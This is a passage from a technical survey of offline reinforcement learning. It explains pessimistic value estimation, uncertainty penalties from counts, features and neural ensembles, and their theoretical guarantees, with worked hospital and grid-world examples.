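Buckman and colleagues tested these predictions in 2020 on their eight-by-eight grid. Each combination of square and move had its own probability of giving a reward of 1, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.75. The agent moved in a random direction with probability 0.2, and the discount factor was 0.99. If a combination was missing from the dataset, its estimated reward was a random number between 0 and 1.

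The researchers compared four methods. An imitation method copied the recorded frequency of each move, and a naive method used the estimates unadjusted. An uncertainty-aware method subtracted a penalty based on counts, and a proximal method (covered in a later section) penalised departures from the recorded behaviour. In the first experiment, every dataset had 2,000 transitions, and the behaviour policy ranged from uniformly random to optimal. In the second, the behaviour policy moved at random half of the time and optimally otherwise, and the datasets ranged from 1 to 200,000 transitions. The researchers averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

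The overall pattern matched the theory:

| Method | As the behaviour policy went from random to optimal | As the dataset grew |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Improved along with the behaviour policy | Stayed limited by the behaviour policy |
| Naive | Did well on varied data and poorly on data from a nearly deterministic policy | Approached the best policy |
| Uncertainty-aware | Did well whenever the data covered a near-optimal policy | Approached the best policy, ahead of the others |
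| Proximal | Followed imitation, somewhat above it | Improved on imitation but did not approach the best policy |

The difference between imitation and the uncertainty-aware method matters when a dataset mixes good and bad behaviour. If a dataset contains a few expert demonstrations and thousands of random moves, an imitator copies the random moves too. The uncertainty-aware method can still follow the expert, and it can use the random moves to learn which of them were bad.

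The experiment supports the pattern the theory predicts but does not test the guarantee itself. The researchers folded all the constants in the penalty into α and chose α = 1 by a manual search, so the penalty for a combination with n records was about 1/√n. The penalty that Hoeffding's inequality justifies, with δ = 0.05, is about 215/√n. Values on this grid cannot exceed 100, and the penalties add up over roughly 100 steps, so the guarantee would be informative only for policies with more than about 46,000 records of every combination they visit. The largest dataset had about 3,100 records per square. A much weaker penalty than the theory requires was evidently enough to steer the learner away from poorly recorded moves.

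### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues call their algorithm pessimistic value iteration. For a task of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, it works as follows:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. At step h, starting with h = H, use the dataset to calculate the estimated update for every state and action, based on the values already computed for step h + 1. Also calculate its uncertainty, Γ.
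3. Subtract Γ from the estimated update.
4. Raise any negative result to zero, and lower any result above H − h + 1 to that number, which is the most reward that the remaining steps can bring.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result.
6. Use that highest result as the state's value at step h, then repeat from line 2 for the previous step.

With Γ set to zero, this is ordinary value iteration on the estimates. The hospital example shows the effect of Γ. Suppose a patient is ill on the first of three days, and the learner has the earlier records, in which the recovery rate is 0.5 over 500 days of treatment and 1 over a single day of waiting. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the learner knows the rewards and knows that recovered patients stay well.

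On the third day there are no later days to consider, so waiting is best and is worth 0.2. Being well that day is worth 1, so recovering by then adds 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality puts the recovery rate after treatment within about 0.07 of the observed 0.5, so the penalty for treating on the second day is 0.07 × 0.8, or about 0.06. One record provides almost no information about the recovery rate after waiting, so the penalty for waiting is the full 0.8. The calculation for the first day works the same way.

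| Day | Action when ill | Estimate | Γ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wait | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Treat | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 1 | Wait | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Treat | 1.27 | 0.10 | 1.17 |

The learner treats an ill patient on the first two days and waits on the third. This is the best policy under the true recovery rates of 0.5 and 0.1, with an expected return of 1.30. A naive learner would wait on all three days and get 0.83, which is 0.47 less.

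### Three sources of suboptimality

Jin and colleagues split the suboptimality of a learned policy exactly into three parts. Two of them, spurious correlation and intrinsic uncertainty, measure the difference between the learner's value for a state and action and the true update. The true update is what the Bellman equation would give using the real rewards and transition probabilities, but the learner's own values for the next step. The third part, optimisation error, measures the difference between the learner's values for two choices of action.

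- Spurious correlation is the total amount by which the learner's values exceed the true updates along the path that the learned policy takes.
- Intrinsic uncertainty is the total amount by which the learner's values fall short of the true updates along the path of the best policy.
- Optimisation error is the learner's value for the best policy's action minus its value for its own choice, added up along the best policy's path. It is never positive if the learner always picks the action it values most.

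For the naive learner in the hospital, spurious correlation is 1.37, because the learner overestimates waiting by 0.72 on the first day and again on the second, when the patient is still ill with probability 0.9. Intrinsic uncertainty is zero, because the estimated recovery rate for treatment happens to be exactly right. Optimisation error is −0.90. The three terms sum to 0.47, the loss found above.

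Spurious correlation is the hardest part to control, and subtracting Γ removes it. If Γ is a valid bound, every value the learner computes is at or below the true update, so spurious correlation cannot be positive. In exchange, the values can now be too low by up to 2Γ, since the estimate itself may be low by Γ and the learner then subtracts another Γ. This only matters along the best policy's path:

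suboptimality ≤ 2 · Σ E*[Γ(s, a)]

The sum runs over the H steps, and E* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter in the real environment. In the hospital, the best policy treats an ill patient on the first day and, with probability 0.5, again on the second. The bound is 2 × (0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06) = 0.26. It includes none of the large penalties for waiting, because the best policy does not wait on those days.

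The factor of 2 equals 1 + α in Buckman and colleagues' bound when α = 1. A learner can calculate Buckman's value uncertainty for any policy, but Jin's bound depends on the true transition probabilities and the unknown best policy. We can therefore use Jin's bound to understand when the algorithm will do well, but a hospital cannot use it to measure how good its learned policy is.

### A limit on every method

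Jin and colleagues also prove how much of this loss is unavoidable in linear problems, where the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Here Γ is a multiplier β times a quantity b(s, a), which is small when the dataset has many records with similar features. (The next section explains how to compute both.) Their algorithm's suboptimality is at most 2β times the sum of b along the best policy's path. They also show that for any algorithm, there is a linear problem and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the algorithm's suboptimality to that sum is at least a fixed positive constant.

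They describe their algorithm as minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a better worst case, up to factors of the dimension and the horizon. β is of the order of d · H, so with 100 features and 20 steps the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor in the thousands. The result shows that the loss must depend on how well the data cover the best policy's path, but it does not rule out much better algorithms. Minimax optimality is also not unique to pessimism, since greedy and optimistic rules can be minimax optimal too, as a later section explains.

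When each state and action has its own feature and transitions are deterministic, b is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that state and action. Suppose the best policy takes ten steps and the dataset has 99 records of each. The sum of b over those steps is 10 × 0.1 = 1. If one of the steps had only 3 records, the sum would rise to 1.4. A million extra records of other actions would leave it at 1.4. Jin and colleagues call this an oracle property, because the bound adapts to the best policy's path as though someone had told the learner which path that was.

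This also explains how the learned policy can be better than the behaviour policy. If doctors often gave a treatment that works badly, the behaviour policy performs badly, but the records of that treatment do not make the bound worse. The bound is small as long as the doctors also gave the best treatment often enough.

### From covering every policy to covering one

Jiang and Xie make the same comparison with concentrability coefficients, which measure how much more often a policy visits a state and action than the data do. Let n be the number of records and C(π) the coefficient of policy π. For a learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value, their bound on the loss is proportional to √(max C(π) / n), where the maximum is over all policies. For a pessimistic learner, the coefficient of a single comparison policy replaces the maximum.

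In the thousand-action example, the largest coefficient was 10,999 and the good action's was 1.1. The number of records needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the coefficient, so the naive guarantee requires 10,000 times as much data. In some tasks, no dataset of practical size would be enough for the naive guarantee. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and however someone collects the data, at least one path makes up no more than a millionth of it. The largest coefficient is therefore at least a million. A pessimistic learner needs enough data on only one good path.

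*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) cites a result that choosing by lower confidence bounds can compete with any policy that the data cover, good or bad. This guarantee is of little use if the data cover only bad policies.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the number of records needed grows in proportion to the number of states, the best policy's coefficient and 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss. Halving ε takes four times as many records. If the coefficient is infinite, improvement on the behaviour policy can't be guaranteed in the worst case, but it can be for many datasets. Suppose doctors toss a coin to choose between treating and waiting, and the best option is a new drug that they have never used. The best policy's coefficient is infinite, so no method can bound the loss from not using the drug. But a few hundred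 records of each existing option are enough to show that treating is better than tossing a coin.

Recent reviews regard much of this theory as settled. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the older requirement that data cover all policies as often too restrictive in practice. It credits Li and colleagues with being the first to establish, for problems with a finite number of states and actions, how many records the best possible method needs under single-policy coverage at every level of accuracy. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also considers this question settled for methods that estimate a model of the environment. Yin and colleagues call single-policy coverage arguably the weakest assumption under which a learner can accurately find the optimal value.

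### Pessimism over a set of value functions

When there are too many states to record each one, learners usually restrict themselves to a family of value functions, such as those a particular neural network can represent. Subtracting a separate penalty at every state and action can then be more cautious than necessary. Suppose that every function in the family values one state at 5 + w and another at 5 − w, and that the data show only that w is between −2 and 2. A policy that leads to each state half of the time is worth 5 whatever w is, ignoring discounting. Taking the lower bound at each state separately gives 3 for both states, and so 3 for the policy. This is too cautious because no single value of w makes both states worth 3.

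*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by applying pessimism once, at the start of the task. For each policy, the method collects all the value functions in the family that are consistent with the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value any of these functions gives to the starting state, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the example with w, the score is 5.

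The method tests whether a function is consistent by comparing its value at each recorded state and action with a target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value that the same function gives to the next state. Because outcomes are random, even the true value function doesn't match every target. The method therefore keeps a candidate function if its mean squared error exceeds that of the best-fitting function in the family by less than a threshold. The threshold falls as the number of records grows, so fewer functions pass.

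If each policy's true value function passes the test, the lowest value in its set can't be higher than the policy's true value, so no policy gets too high a score. The supremum term in Buckman's theorem then disappears, as it does when α = 1. The remaining term is how far a comparison policy's score can fall below its true value. Jiang and Xie show that this depends on that policy's concentrability coefficient, which the algorithm doesn't need as an input.

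The method can also do well where data are missing. Xie and colleagues split the error into one part from states and actions that the data cover and another from those they do not. The second part is zero if all the consistent functions agree closely enough outside the data, which can happen when the family is simple enough to extrapolate well. For linear problems with d features and few actions, their bound implies that the method needs about 1/d as many records as Jin and colleagues' algorithm. With 100 features, that is about a hundredth as many, ignoring constants.

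Followed literally, the method requires a lot of computation because it has to find the worst consistent function for every possible policy. Xie and colleagues therefore also give a practical version, which starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round, it finds a function that gives the current policy a low value while fitting the data well, then shifts the policy towards actions to which this function gives high values. After the last round, it outputs a mixture of all the policies so far, and the user draws one at random at the start of each run. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than the original method's.

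Both versions depend on the choice of family. The original method's guarantee requires the family to contain a good approximation of every candidate policy's true value function. It also requires the threshold to allow for the approximation error, which the learner does not know. If the threshold is too low, the test can reject the true function, and the lowest remaining value may be too high. Steier lists offline learning with a misspecified family as an open problem, because no one has worked out precisely how approximation error, sampling error and poor coverage combine.

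## How is uncertainty computed from counts and known features?

The guarantees in the previous section hold for any valid uncertainty function, but a learner must have specific values to subtract. When there are few enough states and actions to list, it can compute these values from the number of times each state-action pair appears in the data. When there are too many, it can use features that different states and actions share, if the way rewards and transitions depend on those features is known.

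### A margin for every state and action

Buckman and colleagues derive a Bellman uncertainty function by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each state-action pair separately. For a value function v fixed before looking at the data, each record of the pair gives one number, r + γ · v(s′), the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the recorded next state. The estimated update is the average of these numbers and the true update is their expected value, so their difference is the error of a sample mean. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so each number lies between 0 and 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ).

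For outcomes with a range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of an error above ε at no more than 2·exp(−2nε²/R²). As with the thousand actions, we divide the error probability δ equally among all pairs, of which there are S · A. Solving for ε gives

u(s, a) = 1/(1 − γ) · min( √( ln(2SA/δ) / 2n ), 1 )

where n is the number of records of the pair. The minimum caps the result at the trivial bound of 1/(1 − γ). On the eight-by-eight grid, with 256 pairs and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 2.15/√n.

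| Records of the pair | 2.15/√n | Uncertainty as a share of the cap | Uncertainty when γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 100% | 10 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 100% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 96% | 9.6 |
| 25 | 0.43 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 21% | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.2 |

With fewer than five records, the formula is no better than the cap. After that, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many records, but making the error probability δ a hundred times smaller widens the margins by only 22 percent, because δ appears inside a logarithm.

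### When the value function depends on the data

The derivation fixed v in advance, but the definition of Bellman uncertainty covers every v at once. In the earlier example with a million equally likely next states, a value function chosen after seeing 100 records could make the estimated update too high by about 9, while the margin in the table is only 2.1.

We can repair the proof by making it cover every value function. For a given pair, the error is the absolute value of a linear function of v, so it is largest when v takes either its lowest or its highest possible value at each state. There are 2^S such extreme functions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them replaces ln(2SA/δ) with ln(2SA/δ) + S · ln 2, so the margin grows roughly with √S. On the grid, the margin's coefficient rises from 2.15 to 5.18, and a pair needs 27 records before its margin falls below the cap. With a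 million states, it needs about 350,000. Applying the same method to only the true value functions of the 4^64 deterministic policies gives a larger coefficient, 7.0, because there are more policies than extreme functions.

The bound is wider than necessary when each action can lead to only a few next states. Buckman and colleagues suggest combining it with a Good-Turing interval, which estimates the total probability of next states that have not yet appeared from the share of records whose next state appeared exactly once. If 100 records all lead to the same state, that share is zero and the interval is narrow. In the example with a million next states, the share is almost certainly 100 percent and the interval stays wide.

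Another way to reduce the margin is to cover only the value functions that the algorithm can produce. A covering argument picks a finite set of functions such that each of these value functions is very close to one in the set. It then applies the bound to the set and adds a small allowance for the distance. The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the set's size. In the linear algorithm of Jin and colleagues, d regression weights and a d-by-d matrix determine the value function, so the logarithm is of order d² and the margin is proportional to d.

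Sample splitting, described earlier, avoids the need for such a set by updating each value function with records that were not used to compute it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) uses different records in every round of value iteration. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates this algorithm with explicit constants and splits N records into about ln N/(1 − γ) + 1 batches. The largest grid dataset in Buckman and colleagues' experiments had 200,000 transitions, and γ was 0.99. That would give 1,222 batches of about 164 transitions each, fewer than one per state-action pair. The constants in the penalty are also so conservative that a pair would need about 131,000 records in a single batch before its penalty fell below the highest possible value.

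Later proofs reuse the data. For discounted tasks, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022) uses every record in every round and handles the resulting dependence with a leave-one-out argument. Such arguments take one state at a time and compare the computed value function with the solution of an altered problem, in which a single number replaces all the records from that state. The altered solution depends on those records only through that number, so the proof must cover the possible values of one number instead of a whole function.

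For tasks with H steps, Li and colleagues divide the trajectories into two halves. The counts in one half determine how many records of each kind to keep from the other, which makes the kept records behave like independent draws. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts this method and reports that it removes a factor of H from the number of trajectories needed. Some newer work still splits the trajectories into H parts, perhaps because the proof is short. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) does so but notes that better procedures have replaced this one.

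These proofs only need an accurate estimate of the next state's average value under the value function that the algorithm computes. The estimated transition probabilities can still be far from the truth. Li and colleagues point out that the required number of records can be much smaller than S²A, the number of transition probabilities, so an algorithm can learn reliably even with too little data to estimate those probabilities accurately.

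### Bringing in the variance of outcomes

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible outcomes. If an action nearly always has the same result, a few records reveal more than this inequality allows for. An empirical Bernstein bound also uses the variance in the records. In the version by Maurer and Pontil that Buckman and colleagues cite, the margin for a single average is

√( 2 · Var · ln(4/δ) / n ) + 7R · ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1))

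where Var is the sample variance and R is again the width of the range. Suppose that an action succeeds 99 percent of the time. Success gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, while failure gives nothing and leads to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, each record supplies either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. The table shows the margins for this action and for one that always has the same result, with δ = 0.05 and the value function fixed in advance.

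| Records | Hoeffding | Bernstein, 1% failures | Bernstein, no variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

When the records show no variation, only the second term remains, and ten times as many records make the margin ten times smaller. But the second term makes the Bernstein bound looser than Hoeffding's for small samples. With ten records, the second term alone exceeds 10, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 4.3. Sample variance can't be computed from a single record, so *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* gives pairs with at most one record the largest possible penalty.

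Yin and colleagues call the variance in this formula aleatoric uncertainty and the 1/n term epistemic uncertainty. The variance itself is aleatoric, but the formula divides it by n, so the whole margin measures epistemic uncertainty. Randomness in the environment determines how quickly that uncertainty falls as n grows.

Using the variance in the penalty helps most in long tasks. With H steps and a total reward of at most H, the return has a variance of at most H². Each step's randomness accounts for a separate share of this variance, so the steps cannot all be highly variable. The standard deviations along a trajectory sum to at most √(H · H²), or about 89 for 20 steps. A Hoeffding penalty instead uses a range of up to H at every step, which adds up to 400. The number of records needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of this sum, so the Bernstein penalty needs about one-twentieth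 as many.

Li and colleagues combine a Bernstein penalty with sample reuse. In a discounted task, their guarantee requires 1/(1 − γ)² times fewer records (10,000 times fewer when γ = 0.99) than the guarantee for Hoeffding penalties with sample splitting. An earlier method reached the best possible rate in H-step tasks only when the dataset was larger than a multiple of H⁹. The Bernstein penalty changes from round to round because it depends on the variance of the current value function. Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm still converges when γ is at least one half, because each round shrinks the distance to a unique solution by a factor of γ.

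This comparison covers how the requirements grow but ignores the constants. Li and colleagues' proof uses a constant of 144 in the penalty. With that constant, a pair in the 200,000-transition grid dataset would need about 5,700 records before its penalty fell below the cap, and the average pair has about 780. Buckman and colleagues' formula would give that average pair an uncertainty of 8 percent of the cap, but the formula does not cover value functions that depend on the data.

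### Bounds that favour mixing actions

So far each action has had its own margin, but a direct bound on a mixture of actions can be tighter, as noted earlier. Buckman and colleagues obtain one by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the average over actions in a state:

u^π(s) = 1/(1 − γ) · min( √( ln(2SM/δ) / 2 · Σ π(a | s)² / n(s, a) ), 1 )

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, the sum runs over actions, and M is the number of mixtures the learner considers in each state. If the learner considers only single actions, the formula gives the same margins as before.

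Suppose that each of the four moves on a square has 25 records, and that the learner considers choosing evenly among any subset of the moves, which gives it 15 options instead of 4. The extra options widen every margin by about 7 percent, so the margin for a single move becomes 46 percent of the cap. The margin for an even mixture of all four is only 23 percent of the cap. If the four moves have similar estimates, a pessimistic learner should therefore choose among them at random, whereas in the usual Markov decision process some deterministic policy is always optimal. An algorithm that picks the highest-scoring action in each state would miss the mixture.

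For a given M, the sum in this formula is smallest when the policy copies the recorded behaviour, choosing each action in proportion to its number of records. With 90 records of one action and 10 of another, choosing them 90 and 10 percent of the time is equivalent to having 100 records of a single action. The advantage over always choosing the first action is only about 5 percent here, so a modest difference in estimated value would outweigh it.

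### Uncertainty from known features

Counts are useless if the learner rarely sees the same state twice. In the linear problems introduced earlier, the learner can instead use each pair's list of d known features, written φ(s, a). Jin and colleagues estimate the update by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Their uncertainty function is

Γ(s, a) = β · √( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ), with Λ = Σ φφᵀ + λI

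The sum runs over the recorded pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ, the strength of the ridge penalty, is set to 1. The square root is b(s, a) from the previous section. Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of the feature space, so b is large when φ(s, a) points in a direction with little data.

Suppose one drug has the features (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), with 99 records of each. Λ is then a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 100. A combined treatment with the features (0.6, 0.8) has never been tried, but its b is √(0.36/100 + 0.64/100) = 0.1, the same as for each drug alone. If the second drug had only 3 records, the combination's b would rise to √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4) ≈ 0.40. A million more records of the first drug would leave it at about 0.40, because they provide no information about the second.

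When each pair has its own feature, b depends only on the pair's count, because each φ(s, a) has a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere. Λ is then diagonal and its entries are the counts plus λ. The uncertainty becomes

Γ(s, a) = β / √( n(s, a) + λ )

which has the same dependence on the count as the Hoeffding margin. The multiplier is much larger, though. Jin and colleagues set β = c · d · H · √(ln(2dHK/ξ)), where K is the number of trajectories, ξ is the error probability and c is an unspecified constant. With 256 pairs, 20 steps, 1,000 trajectories and ξ = 0.05, β is about 1,120 · c · H, compared with 2.15 · H for Hoeffding's inequality. Most of the difference comes from the factor d, which is 256 here and which sample splitting would reduce to √d, or 16.

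In a Bayesian interpretation of the formula, with a normal prior on the regression weights and noise of variance 1, b is the posterior standard deviation of the prediction for that pair. One more record of the pair would provide ½ · ln(1 + b²) of information about the weights. For the combined treatment, this is 0.005 when b is 0.1 and 0.076 when b is 0.40, or about 15 times as much. Jin and colleagues extend the method to kernels, which replace an explicit list of features with a measure of similarity between pairs. The number of features can then be infinite, and a measure of the most information that a given number of records could provide replaces d.

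Like Hoeffding's inequality, the linear formula ignores the variance of outcomes. Yin and colleagues describe a version that divides each record's squared error by an estimate of its variance. A record with a variance of 4 then counts a quarter as much as one with a variance of 1, both in the regression and in Λ. The weighting removes the explicit factor of H from the main part of the penalty but adds a term of order H⁴√d/n, where n is here the number of trajectories. Ignoring constants, with 20 steps and 100 features, the added term exceeds the highest possible return until the dataset has 80,000 trajectories.

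All these formulas assume that the linear model is right. If the two drugs interact, the combined treatment could be dangerous even though b is 0.1, and more records of each drug alone would only make b smaller. Steier warns that applying linear bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value functions by ridge regression and checking whether their one-step errors on held-out data grow with the length of the task, which would indicate that the features are inadequate.

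### An adversary who chooses the environment

Research on robust Markov decision processes derives similar penalties in a different way. The learner starts with a set of environments consistent with the data. It evaluates each policy in the environment from the set that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. If the set contains the true environment, no policy's worst-case value can exceed its true value. Buckman and colleagues note that algorithms resembling their pessimistic one had already appeared in this literature, citing work from 1997.

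In the three-day hospital example from the previous section, subtracting Γ gave the value that would result if an adversary set the recovery rate to about 0.43 after treatment and 0 after waiting. The deduction depended on the difference in value between a well patient and an ill one, because changing the recovery rate would have done no harm if both had been worth the same.

In that calculation, the adversary chose the worst rate for each action on each day separately. A set of environments that allows this is called sa-rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state-action pair does not limit its choices for any other. Buckman and colleagues' Hoeffding margins for separate pairs can be seen as defining such a set. Value iteration is then easy to compute, because it only needs to find the worst case for one pair at a time. Randomising among actions does not help, because the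 adversary can lower every action's value to its minimum at once.

An s-rectangular set only requires the adversary's choices to be independent between states. Within a state, the possibilities for different actions can be linked. Buckman and colleagues compare their direct bound on mixtures to this case, and the correspondence can be made exact. Leaving aside the cap, suppose that the adversary can lower each action's outcome by an amount e(a), subject to

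Σ n(s, a) · e(a)² ≤ B

for a fixed budget B. The most it can take from a policy is √( B · Σ π(a | s)² / n(s, a) ), which has the same form as the bound for mixtures. With two equally recorded actions, it could lower either one by, say, 0.4, but it could lower both by only 0.28. A policy that chooses evenly between them therefore loses at most 0.28.

Both kinds of set still let the adversary choose the worst case in every state at once. If a policy passes through 20 different states and each has a margin of 0.1, the total deduction is 2. If the estimation errors are independent, a direct bound on their sum would be about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. Buckman and colleagues mention more recent work on robust decision processes that goes beyond s-rectangular sets and could tighten the value uncertainty. With such sets, as with other bounds that do not decompose by state, the learner can no longer find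 the worst case one state at a time.

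## How is uncertainty computed for neural value estimates?

The formulas for counts and features work when the states can be listed or the relevant features are known. In many tasks, such as controlling a robot from camera images, neither is possible, so offline learners usually estimate values with a neural network. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to compute a useful Bellman uncertainty function for such estimates. The only valid function available was the trivial one, which returns 1/(1 − γ) everywhere. Training on one record changes the network's weights, and therefore its estimates for many other states and actions. The number of records of a state-action pair is thus a poor guide to the error of its estimate, and inequalities such as Hoeffding's do not apply.

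Since then, researchers have built many offline algorithms around neural uncertainty estimates, and some score well on benchmarks. The theory has advanced much less. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) noted in *Why So Pessimistic?* that provably correct estimates still required very simple environments, typically with a finite number of states and actions or with linear dynamics and rewards. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) leave guarantees for finite datasets to future work. The methods below produce numbers that tend to be larger where value estimates are worse, but for neural networks, none has been proven to bound the error with probability 1 − δ, as Buckman and colleagues' definition requires.

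### Disagreement between networks

The most common approach is to train an ensemble, which is several networks with the same task but different random starting weights. Training pushes all of them to match the same recorded outcomes, so their estimates end up close together for well-recorded pairs. Nothing forces them to agree on pairs missing from the data, where their estimates still depend on the starting weights. The spread of the estimates can therefore serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. (Ensembles of environment models and of reward models, covered in later sections, use the same idea.)

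Suppose the hospital records so many measurements for each patient that no two states are alike, and it trains five value networks. For one patient, they give these estimates:

| | Usual treatment | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 8.1, 8.2, 8.2, 8.2, 8.3 | 6.9, 7.7, 8.4, 9.1, 9.9 |
| Mean | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 1.05 |
| Minimum | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 8.14 | 7.35 |

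A naive learner picks the new drug because it has the higher mean, while a learner that uses the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation, picks the usual treatment.

Training also uses these numbers to compute targets for earlier states. Suppose a recorded day with a reward of 0 led to this patient's state, where the current policy would give the new drug. With γ = 0.9, the naive target for that day is 0.9 × 8.4 = 7.6. Using the minimum lowers it to 0.9 × 6.9 = 6.2, and using the mean minus one standard deviation lowers it to 0.9 × 7.35 = 6.6.

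*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses the minimum of several value estimates. Its algorithm, SAC-N, adapts soft actor-critic, a popular online method in which one network chooses actions and two others estimate their values. Soft actor-critic already uses the smaller of its two estimates to counter overestimation, and SAC-N simply increases the number of value networks to N. In each training step, the policy picks an action for the next state of every sampled record. The lowest of the N estimates for that action is used to compute the target, and all N networks are updated towards this target. The policy is then updated to favour actions whose lowest estimate is high.

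Taking the minimum is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. If the estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the average minimum is approximately

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) · σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14…, not a policy. The multiple is about 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. In SAC-N, the size of the ensemble therefore also sets the pessimism coefficient, and doubling the coefficient from its value at 10 networks takes about 500. An algorithm that subtracts a chosen multiple of the standard deviation keeps the estimator and the decision rule apart. With the five estimates above, it would pick the new drug for any multiple below about 0.2.

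An and colleagues tested whether the spread behaves as expected, using ten networks and recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Throughout training, the gap between the mean and the minimum was much larger for random actions than for the behaviour policy's actions. SAC-N also outperformed conservative Q-learning on various tasks, but it needed 500 networks to learn stably on one dataset from Hopper, a one-legged robot.

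This appears to happen because the networks often extrapolate in the same direction. Suppose three networks all value a recorded drug dose at 8, and their estimates rise by 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 for each extra unit. One unit beyond the recorded dose, the standard deviation of their estimates is only about 0.01, although the data contain nothing about that dose. If the slopes were −0.3, 0 and 0.3, the standard deviation would be 0.24. An and colleagues found that SAC-N performed worse when the slopes were more alike.

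The second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term to the training loss that penalises networks whose value estimates have similar slopes at recorded actions. When an action consists of several numbers, such as the torques on a robot's joints, each network has a vector of slopes. If every vector has length 1, their total variance is one minus the squared length of their average, so shortening the average spreads them out. Adding this term cut the number of networks needed by up to 90%. But it also increases the spread of value estimates near recorded actions, whether or not those estimates are wrong.

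Larger or more varied ensembles also cannot reveal an error that all members share. In Bastani and colleagues' treatment example, the straight lines in an ensemble would all give nearly the same wrong prediction at the maximum dose.

### Shared targets can turn a penalty into a bonus

SAC-N trains all its networks on one shared target, which it has already lowered to account for uncertainty. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this can make the final value higher than it would have been without pessimism. This happens because lowering a network's estimate for one input can raise its estimate for another, just as pulling down one end of a fitted line can lift the other.

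For example, suppose the state-action pair A follows one record and the pair B follows a second record. The networks' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 at A and 4 at B. Suppose also that lowering the second record's target by 1 raises every network's estimate at A by 0.5. With γ = 0.9, subtracting one standard deviation at B lowers the second record's target by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which raises the estimates at A by 1.8. The algorithm then subtracts only 1 at A, so the supposed lower bound there is 0.8 higher than the estimate without pessimism.

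Alternatively, each network can compute its target from its own estimate, and the algorithm can subtract the spread only when choosing actions. A network that is 4 too high at B then raises its own target for the second record by 3.6, which lowers its estimate at A by 1.8. If the initial errors at A and B are independent, the standard deviation at A becomes √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.1. The algorithm subtracts this standard deviation once. Since a standard deviation is never negative, the result cannot exceed the ensemble mean.

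Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks, an idealisation whose training follows exact formulas. Let C be the matrix of effects that each record's target has on each estimate at a next state, and let Δ be the vector of differences between networks that come from their starting weights. After many rounds of training, the penalties are

shared targets: (I + γC + γ²C² + …) · √E[Δ²]

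independent targets: √E[ ((I + γC + γ²C² + …) Δ)² ]

The squares and square roots apply to each entry separately, and E is the average over starting weights. With shared targets, C multiplies the standard deviation after the square root is taken, so negative entries in C can make the penalty negative. With independent targets, the square root comes last, so the penalty is at least zero. The result is then no higher than the ensemble's mean, but it can still be too high if that mean is far above the true value.

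To show that the problem can occur, they constructed a task in which each state and each action consists of 30 random numbers. The dataset has five episodes of five steps, the discount factor is 0.5, and the value models are linear. They ran 1,000 simulations and discarded those in which the values would not have converged. In 221 of the rest, the penalty became a bonus for at least one next state. Because they designed the task to expose this failure, we can infer little from its frequency here about how often it occurs in ordinary tasks.

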